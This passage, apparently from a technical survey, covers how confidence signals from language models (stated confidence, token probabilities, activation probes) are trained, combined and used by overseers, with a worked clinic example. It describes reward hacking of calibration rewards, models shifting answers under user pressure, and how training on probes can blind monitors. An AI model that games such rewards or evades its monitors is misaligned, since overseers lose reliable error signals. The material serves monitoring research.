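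The overseer can score both G12C and G12D after the original question alone, and again after the doctor's message. Any added text can move the signals, so the overseer should also test a neutral message, such as "please answer again", as a control. If the doctor's message moves every signal toward G12D much more than the neutral one does, it has changed the model's evaluation, and only the readings from before the message reflect the original one.

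*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses a related check that needs no access to the model's internals. It repeats the original question without the persuasive argument to see whether the changed answer remains. The rest of the conversation must stay in the prompt, because in a new chat a model with fixed weights has no record of the persuasion, and a different answer would reflect only random sampling.

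People can also attack confidence scores deliberately, and signals that withstand an honest mistake may not withstand an attack.

None of these comparisons shows whether the user was right. When Tran's simulated user supplied the correct answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors. A correct claim can move the signals just as a false one does, so the clinic has to check the claim about sotorasib against a source outside the conversation.

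## What happens when a confidence signal becomes a training target

Training changes a confidence signal in every conversation, while a user's message can change it only within one. Some developers now train models specifically to give better confidence scores, which can undo much of the overconfidence caused by rewarding models only for correctness. But these scores may be less accurate outside training, which changes what an overseer can learn from them.

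### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model answers a question and states a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the answer's contribution to the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

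$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

In the last form, the model loses $(q-p)^2$ for any gap between its stated confidence $q$ and the true probability $p$ that its answer is right, so its best choice is $q = p$. That leaves $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right ($p = 0.7$). The model earns an average reward of 0.49 if it states 0.7, 0.43 if it states 0.95, and 0.45 if it states 0.5. If it switches to an answer with a 40% chance of being right and states 0.4, it earns only 0.16. Under RLVR alone, the original answer would earn 0.7 on average, regardless of the stated confidence.

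A reward for calibration alone would fail because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An honest confidence of 0.7 would incur an average penalty of 0.21. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and gives conditions that prevent it.

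Adding the correctness term doesn't always help. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, honest confidence earns

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. On questions in that range, the model does better with a certainly wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports exactly this on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, for an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0. The model trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Someone who compared only the ECEs would have picked the useless model.

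Penalizing the absolute gap $|q-a|$ instead pushes confidence toward 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this penalty for token confidence. At $p = 0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On a set of diagnostic cases, it covered more of the correct conditions than three samples from an ordinary RLCR model (0.77 against 0.65 on the paper's measure) and used about a third of the tokens. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

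### Questions without an answer key

Computing RLCR's reward requires knowing whether the answer is right. A clinic could use RLCR on drug questions with known answers, but not on free-text summaries of a patient's options, which have no answer key. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests replacing labels with agreement among samples or among several models. This fails when the model makes the same error consistently, because agreement would then reward high confidence in a wrong answer.

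Training a model to report its confidence honestly on checkable questions carries over in part to unfamiliar questions that have answer keys. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on math problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.145 on other math problems and 0.312 on general questions, compared with 0.469 for the untrained model on the general questions. These results are little evidence of calibration on questions without answer keys, because measuring calibration requires the same correctness labels as the reward. A clinic could find out whether a model is calibrated on such questions only by paying experts to grade a sample of its answers.

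*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training, whether a verifiable reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. Its experiments cover small models on a synthetic task, code and school math. The paper describes larger models and open-ended tasks as untested.

Calibration is hard to train on long answers even when each claim can be graded. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained jointly for factual accuracy and calibration gave most of its claims a confidence close to 1. A claim with confidence 1 loses no points if it is right and a full point if it is wrong, so the calibration reward mostly measured how many claims were wrong, which the accuracy reward already did. It rose during training mainly because more of the claims were right. A rising calibration reward therefore doesn't prove that confidence has started to track correctness.

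### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. A response with the right answer earns 0.99 if its stated confidence is 0.9, but 0.75 if its stated confidence is 0.5. The reasoning in the second response therefore gets less credit because of the stated confidence, even though the solution is equally correct.

The method of Ma and colleagues, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the two parts separately. The model writes its solution and then its confidence in a separate block. The correctness reward affects only the solution's tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence is a mixture of the response's own grade and the share of right answers in its group of eight:

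$$t = \lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a.$$

If six of eight answers are right and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's share of right answers is a less noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right than a single grade. Including each answer's own grade trains the model to rate right answers above wrong ones.

Averaged over five sets of math problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

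Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these results. They prove that in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration, but they treat accuracy as fixed when deriving the calibration update. Improving accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and with a squared loss this effect is large enough to remove the conflict. Their reward also uses the absolute gap, which has the flaw described above. In the example with six of eight right, a model whose confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones would earn the most reward by stating 0.875, although 0.75 would be calibrated.

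### A confidence score that training can adjust directly

A written confidence is a sampled piece of text, so a training algorithm can only reward or punish the number that happened to come up. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replace it with a score that training can adjust directly. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, the confidence is

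$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)} = \sigma(z_H - z_L),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the raw scores (logits) behind those probabilities. If $z_H$ exceeds $z_L$ by 0.85, the confidence is 0.70. Like P(True), this is a token probability for a verdict on the answer.

CREDO's training minimizes $(c-t)^2$, where $t$ is the same kind of mixed target as in DCPO. The squared loss avoids the problem with the absolute gap, but the mixed target still pulls confidence toward the model's average accuracy on the question. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose grade was far from the predicted confidence, such as confident errors. Without this weighting, accuracy on math fell from 75.3% to 72.1%.

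These are the results for Qwen3-8B on math problems, from one training run per method:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded only for correctness | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

CREDO is best on every measure, but the fourth row may matter more to an overseer. The method in that row trains an extra output to predict correctness but doesn't use its score to train the answers. It achieved most of CREDO's advantage in calibration and ranking on math, but less of it on code, where its ECE was 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. So an overseer can get a good confidence score without training the model to report its confidence.

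CREDO also gives the overseer finer control, with 372 usable thresholds on math compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 96.2% were right with CREDO, 94.1% with DCPO and 91.0% with RLCR. CREDO kept its advantage on unfamiliar questions. After training only on code, it had an ECE of 0.117 on math, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO.

### Numbers the model never tries

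Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Wang and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not improve its AUROC, because the model kept stating one of a few high numbers.

The mathematics explains why. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

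$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. Take an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and a model that states either 0.95 or 0.3. The second number is much better, with an expected penalty of 0.21 instead of 0.63. But if the model states it only 1% of the time, the push toward it is 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

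Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the response's grade and the question's success rate. Then they select an equal number of responses for each confidence value, so that low values are as common as high ones in the training data. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

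Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved the ECE and AUROC of all five methods tested. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE but made ranking on general questions worse (AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612), so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

Three of the studies trained Qwen3-8B on similar math problems with both RLCR and DCPO, and they disagree about which is better:

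| Study | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |

The figures from Fan and colleagues are averages over three runs. The test sets and training settings differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are fair. DCPO has higher accuracy in two studies and lower ECE in two, but not the same two. Both methods clearly reduce overconfidence compared with a correctness-only reward in the first and third studies. The differences between the two methods are small enough to depend on the setup, so we should also be cautious about methods that only their inventors have tested, including CREDO and CalibSFT.

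### Confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state its confidence in its answer, $c_a$, and in the reasoning behind it, $c_r$. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward, equal to $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2$ if the answer is right and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2$ if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns the full reward only if the two confidences match, and a wrong answer earns less the more confident the model is in its reasoning.

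After training on math, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17 on general questions with RL-ARC, compared with 0.22 with RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66, and its accuracy was about the same. Part of the gain in calibration may come from the reward's built-in bias toward low confidence. With both weights set to 1 for illustration, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 0.58. This counteracts overconfidence, but an already well-calibrated model would learn to understate its confidence.

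Lee and Lee also tested a separate confidence estimator, trained on a correctness-only model's answers to math problems. It ranked math answers as well as RL-ARC did, with an AUROC of 0.83, but on general questions its AUROC fell to 0.57, against 0.69 for RL-ARC. A separate predictor like the one in the CREDO comparison could fail in the same way on new kinds of questions.

### Training one signal to copy another

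Developers can also train stated confidence to imitate a better signal. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B, using a plan registered before the experiment. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (This target needs an answer key, so it isn't self-consistency in the usual sense of agreement among samples.)

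The registered experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan excluded every question on which the most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to output a confidence of 95% almost every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all the questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and these answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. On the original model, the main probe had reached an AUROC of 0.805 without changing any answers, so it would have been the better option for an overseer with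 access to the activations.

A probe's scores can also be the training target. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tunes reasoning models to state the scores of a calibrated probe, which gives users who see only the text the probe's information. After this training, however, agreement between the two signals is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose each signal gives a high score to 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of wrong answers would get high scores from both. If stated confidence copies the probe perfectly, the figure is 20%, and checking the second signal adds nothing.

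Agreement among samples can become a training target too. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. This addresses the main weakness of semantic entropy, which is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. But agreement is then no longer an independent check on the model, so an overseer who had used it that way would need a different one.

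### Probes as rewards

The methods described so far train an output of the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers, where checking every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, they used probes to score what the model wrote and rewarded the model for high scores.

All the probes learned from the original model's activations, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. While the model writes, one monitoring probe locates factual claims and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe's score passes a threshold, the model has to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two reward probes then assess whether a retraction or correction was good.

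The researchers fed the trained model's text into a frozen copy of the original model and applied the reward probes there, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect its reward. They multiplied the probe's score by ratings for readability and relevance, which penalized unnatural text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

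The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it doesn't come from the trained model alone.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the same answer | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

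The 58% reduction also required the system to generate 32 versions of each correction and pick the best. With the same monitoring and with corrections in its text, the original model already made about 31% fewer false claims. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so its 10% reduction did not come from saying less. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded these results, so any consistent mistake by Gemini would be hard to detect in them.

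The monitoring probes still worked on the trained model's activations. With corrections in the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision 0.85), and they caught 56% of the false claims (recall 0.56). Without corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. These probes had never been part of the reward, so the test shows that a monitor can still work after a model is trained on related probes.

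The researchers ran the reward probes on the original model's activations and on the trained model's, and compared how well the system chose among 32 corrections in each case. The success rates were practically the same. This was a single run, and it tested only whether the probes still picked good corrections, not whether their scores were still calibrated.

### Scoring an output and differentiating through a probe

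How much training on a probe endangers it depends on how the probe's score enters the update. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $y$ a response to the prompt $x$, and $r_\theta(y)$ the score of a probe that reads the model's own activations. The full gradient of the expected score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

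The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. If one response scores 0.9 and another 0.3, the model becomes more likely to write the one that scored 0.9. The second part changes the parameters so that the same response gets a higher score, by directly changing the activations that the probe reads.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO treat the score as a fixed number and use only the first part of the gradient. Prasad and colleagues go further by having their probe read a frozen model, so the score depends only on the text and the second part is exactly zero. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, that model's activations can still drift as a side effect of other changes, even though the update leaves out the second part.

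CREDO deliberately differentiates through its confidence score, but its loss uses graded answers to raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. A reward for a high probe score doesn't check whether the answer is right, because the probe's output is itself the standard.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers object to any training on a model's internals, because they want to keep the internals for monitoring. A model's text already reflects heavy training for approval, and its activations are one of the few other places to look for a problem. Training on a probe's score can lower the score without removing the behaviour the probe should detect. An overseer could then no longer tell from a low score whether the problem had gone away.

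Others reply that all training toward honesty uses some imperfect measure, whether from a rater, an answer key or a probe. They consider training on a probe acceptable as long as other measures, called held-out signals, stay out of training and can still reveal a failure. The probe then loses some of its value as a monitor, but the overseer can check the result with the held-out signals.

A held-out confidence signal is a useful check only to the extent that it is independent of the signal used in training. A second probe at the same layer, trained on the same labels, will probably share many of the first probe's mistakes. A probe trained on different questions, with labels from another source, is a better check, and a fresh sample of answers graded by experts is better still.

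A held-out signal can also become a target even if no one adds it to the reward. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best reading on the held-out probe, that choice favors versions on which the probe is wrong. To check the chosen version, the developer would need another measure, used only once at the end.

Prasad and colleagues report results that support the reply in one case. They argue that learning the intended behaviour was easier for their model than evading the probe, and they accept that further optimization might change this. The case was also favourable, because a model can often correct or withdraw a doubtful claim without losing much else that training rewards. Their result is a poor guide to cases where training rewards honest behaviour less.

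### Direct and incidental pressure

Training puts direct pressure on a confidence signal when it rewards the signal itself, and incidental pressure when it rewards something else and changes the signal as a side effect. These pressures affect the three confidence signals differently.

Stated confidence gets worse when training affects it only as a side effect, as RLHF did, but improves when training targets it directly with a reward that uses graded answers and a suitable penalty. The improvement is largest on questions like those in training. The activations remain informative after direct training, since a probe still ranked answers best on the DCPO-trained model that Sarfati and colleagues tested.

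Training only for correctness makes token confidence more extreme, but training a token's probability directly with labels can turn it into a good confidence score, as in CREDO. The score then has to come from the tokens that training targeted, because calibrating the probabilities of H and L doesn't by itself calibrate those of the words in the answer.

Probes have mostly kept their ranking ability when training doesn't target them, but there is much less evidence about what happens when it does. Prasad and colleagues trained only one model, for 360 steps, and protected the reward by having the probes read a frozen copy of the model. Their probes also judged claims and corrections rather than the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a correctness probe would stay reliable if it read the model being trained and supplied its reward.

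## Deciding what to do when the signals disagree

When a model states 95% confidence in an answer and a probe gives it 40%, an overseer can accept the answer, look for more evidence or send it to a person. Neither signal deserves to win every time. The right choice depends on how well each one has predicted errors on the same task and on what a missed error would cost. The overseer can work through it in seven steps:

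1. List the signals that the available access allows. Text alone gives stated confidence and agreement among samples. Token probabilities add token confidence and P(True), and activations add a probe.
2. Find out which of these signals developers have trained the model on, and keep a held-out signal to check them.
3. Set aside any signal that no one has tested on this task since the model's last update.
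4. Combine the remaining signals into one estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong.
5. If the signals disagree about an answer, run a cheap check that could explain why.
6. Review answers in order of estimated error, and stop when a review costs more than the errors it is likely to prevent.
7. Grade a random sample of the accepted answers, and go back to step 3 if it contains too many errors.

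If no signal remains after step 3, the overseer can't base the decision on confidence and should instead review the answers whose errors would do the most harm.

### What each level of access adds

An overseer who can only see a model's text can still ask for its stated confidence, but how much that helps depends on what other signals the overseer has. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combined stated confidence with a score computed from the model's written reasoning. Adding stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.112 for a Claude model on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of academic questions, but by only 0.002 for a Gemini model on medical exam questions. Stated confidence alone had a good AUROC of 0.751 on the medical questions, so the reasoning score must have contained most of the same information.

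Activations can be redundant in the same way. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) predicted errors from the text of the prompt and response, token scores and agreement among samples, then measured how much the AUROC rose when they added the score from a probe of the activations. When the models had to recall the catalogue numbers of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, the probe added only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice security questions, it added 0.029 and 0.060, respectively.

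The probe did well on its own in the recall task, but so did a classifier that saw only the numbers in Qwen's responses. A response counted as wrong if it contained a catalogue number that didn't exist, and this classifier had an AUROC of 0.983, so the probe could add almost nothing. A probe added more on reasoning problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a text-based classifier, and adding the probe's score to the text features gave a clear gain. An overseer with full access should therefore build the simpler predictor first and keep the probe only if it improves predictions on held-out answers.

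### Training history and model updates

If the overseer can't find out whether developers rewarded a model for its confidence reports, the overseer has to test the reports on graded answers to decide how far to trust them. The test has to follow the fair-comparison procedure, because Kim and Kang showed that the prompt alone can change which signal looks better.

A probe's test results may also no longer hold after the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, lowered it by that much in 43–54% of cases.

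The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all updates, probes for personal data had such drops in 57% of cases and probes for refusals in 8%. An overseer therefore can't assume that one probe still works because another has stayed stable. Small updates can also do damage. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 percentage points.

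In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones, which requires no labels. This repair is worth trying first, but none of these probes predicted whether an answer was correct, so a repaired correctness probe still needs testing on freshly graded answers.

### What each disagreement suggests

The following defaults apply to signals that have passed such a test.

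| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated high, internal low | The model habitually states high numbers, or an unusual wording lowers token confidence. | Recompute token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer. Then sample more answers or consult a source. | Send the answer to review. |
| Stated low, internal high | Training or a user's challenge made the model cautious, or the text contains a doubt that the internal signal misses. | Read the reason the model gives. Score the answer again without the challenge. | Accept only if such answers have a low error rate in the test data. |
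| Token high, probe low | Post-training inflated token confidence, the error is a common one, or the probe has gone stale. | Compute P(True), and check whether probe scores have fallen for most answers. | Review the answer. If most probe scores have fallen, retest the probe. |

The sotorasib answer from the beginning fits the first pattern, which is common in small models. On MMLU-Pro, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence, and the gap was largest when the model spread its token probability over several options. Kumaran found that stated confidence followed how likely the model was to keep its answer more closely than it followed correctness, which suggests one reason for the gap.

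Asking the model to check its own answer is a weak next step, because Gemma 3 27B marked most of its wrong trivia answers as correct in the test by Kumaran and colleagues. Sampling more answers is better, but if the samples all give G12D, the clinic still has to look up the drug.

When a model states low confidence but its internal score is high, the stated doubt may still be well founded. The model may write that the question is ambiguous or that a drug's label has changed recently, and a probe trained on ordinary exam questions may not detect either problem. But if the model gives no reason and its stated confidence fell only after a user objected, the readings from before the objection are the better guide.

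A high token score shouldn't override a low score from a recently tested probe, because post-training tends to inflate token confidence. When the token score is low and the probe score is high, the overseer can group several samples by meaning to check whether the low token score reflects only uncertainty about phrasing.

Zhang and colleagues give similar advice, based on their comparison of 30 models:

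| What the overseer sees | Recommended use of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Scores cluster near 9 or 10 out of 10, or hardly vary | Avoid it for fine distinctions. |
| Stated confidence is much higher than token confidence | Flag the answer, abstain, rerank the candidates or sample more answers. |
| Scores vary and follow correctness or internal confidence on held-out data | Use it to rank or weight answers, but not as a probability. |
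| A change of tone or framing raises the scores without improving their link to token confidence | Treat the rise as inflation. |

The third row is too permissive. A link between stated and internal confidence doesn't show that stated confidence can find errors, because both signals can be wrong about the same answers. The overseer needs evidence that stated confidence is linked to correctness. The second row is sensible but untested, since Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many errors such flags would catch.

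### A small test of weighted voting

Zhang and colleagues tested stated confidence as a weight in a vote. For each question in eight classification tasks, they drew 16 answers from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and counted each answer in proportion to its stated confidence. If ten answers choose B with a confidence of 5 out of 10 and six choose A with a confidence of 9, B wins an ordinary vote by 10 to 6, but A wins the weighted vote by 54 to 50.

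| Voting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One vote per answer, no confidence requested | 73.1% |
| Three verbal levels, weighted 3, 2 and 1 | 75.3% |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

The finer scale did better, perhaps because its weights varied more. But the first method used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may come from the change of prompt. A fairer baseline would take the answers from the third method and count each one once. The test, which Zhang and colleagues call an illustration, also covers a single model whose internal signals weren't available, so it can't show what to do when stated and internal confidence disagree.

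### An invented example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a clinic's model has answered 1,000 different drug questions and experts have graded every answer. The numbers in this example are invented. The clinic has labeled each answer's stated confidence and probe confidence as high or low.

| Stated confidence | Probe confidence | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 700 | 35 | 5% |
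| High | Low | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Low | High | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Low | Low | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |

Reviewing the 200 answers with low probe confidence catches 110 of the 165 errors, while reviewing the 180 answers with low stated confidence catches 70. The probe is the better signal, but stated confidence adds information. Among answers with high probe confidence, 20% are wrong when stated confidence is low, compared with 5% when it is high.

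A logistic regression uses both. Let $S$ be 1 if stated confidence is low and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the same for probe confidence. Fitting the regression to the table gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.79 + 1.01\,S + 2.60\,P,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong. A low probe score multiplies the odds of an error by about 13 ($e^{2.60}$), and a low stated score multiplies them by about 2.7. The estimated chance of an error is 69% if both scores are low, 45% if only the probe score is low, 14% if only the stated score is low and 6% if both are high. This sets the order of review. If the staff can check only 150 answers, they should take all 80 answers with two low scores and then 70 of those with only a low probe score, which would catch about 85 errors.

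The estimates differ somewhat from the observed rates because the formula assumes that a low stated score has the same effect on the odds at every probe score. Adding a term for $S \times P$ removes this assumption and reproduces the table exactly. In practice, the clinic would use the scores themselves instead of dividing them into high and low, which would also rank the answers within each group. It would fit the regression on one set of graded answers and check it on another.

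How far down the list to go depends on costs. If a review costs $C_r$ and a missed error costs $C_m$, a review is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_m > C_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_r}{C_m}.$$

The table shows the total cost of four policies. The unit is the cost of one review, and reviewers catch every error they look at.

| Cost of a missed error | Review if the chance of error exceeds | No reviews | 200 with a low probe score | 300 with any low score | All 1,000 |
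|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 660 | 420 | 440 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 1,650 | 750 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4,950 | 1,850 | 1,350 | 1,000 |

If missing an error is 4 times as bad as having to do a review, the clinic should review only the answers with a low probe score. If it is 10 times as bad, the clinic should also review those with a low stated score. If it is 30 times as bad, the clinic should review everything, because even a 5% chance of an error then justifies a review. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the errors, each review prevents less harm, so the chance of error needed to justify one rises by a quarter, for example from 10% to 12.5%.

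### When a good ranking doesn't give a usable threshold

The invented clinic has plenty of graded answers, and its questions don't change. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a threshold can fail badly without those advantages. The experiments used AgentDojo, a test in which text returned by an agent's tools contains an attacker's instructions. A probe predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions, with a high AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

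A second probe used a threshold meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. AUROC can't reveal either problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases an overseer needs to set a threshold. Suppose the overseer sets it at the most suspicious score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The chance that more than 5% of new harmless cases will exceed it is at most $0.95^m$, which first falls below 5% at $m = 59$. For a confidence score, the harmless cases are correct answers, and a false alarm is a correct answer sent to review. The 59 cases are enough to limit false alarms, but they don't show whether the threshold catches any errors.

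For agents, false alarms accumulate over a task. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an error-free task has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. The overseer should therefore set the threshold based on whole tasks if a person will review whole tasks. Gao didn't measure the cost of those reviews, so the study can't show which threshold would have been worth using.

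### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already run probes on live traffic, mainly to detect misuse or personal data. These systems show what resources monitoring requires and how to combine a probe with a slower check, but not how well a probe finds wrong answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a probe to guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The linear probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is a weighted sum of the two raw scores, as in the clinic's regression, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

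In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the system.

The probe and the classifier complemented each other because their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers. (Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the weights for this comparison, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would on new data.) An overseer choosing a second signal should likewise look for one that makes different mistakes, even if another has a slightly higher AUROC.

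Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by weighting the error rates: 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Ordinary requests got the largest weight because they vastly outnumber attacks. The table compares a simple probe, the probe they selected for further tests and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the requests from their text.

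| Error rate | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

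Both probes were trained only on short prompts. The simple one averaged its scores over all the tokens, so a short attack in a long document barely affected the result. The selected probe instead based its score on the most suspicious short stretch of text. An overseer who had tested the simple probe only on short prompts would not have seen this failure coming.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Flash. The probe classified requests when its score was very high or very low, and Flash classified the rest. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it cost about one fiftieth as much. The clinic could similarly accept answers with a very low estimated chance of error, send those with a high one to a person, and sample more answers or search a drug database for the rest.

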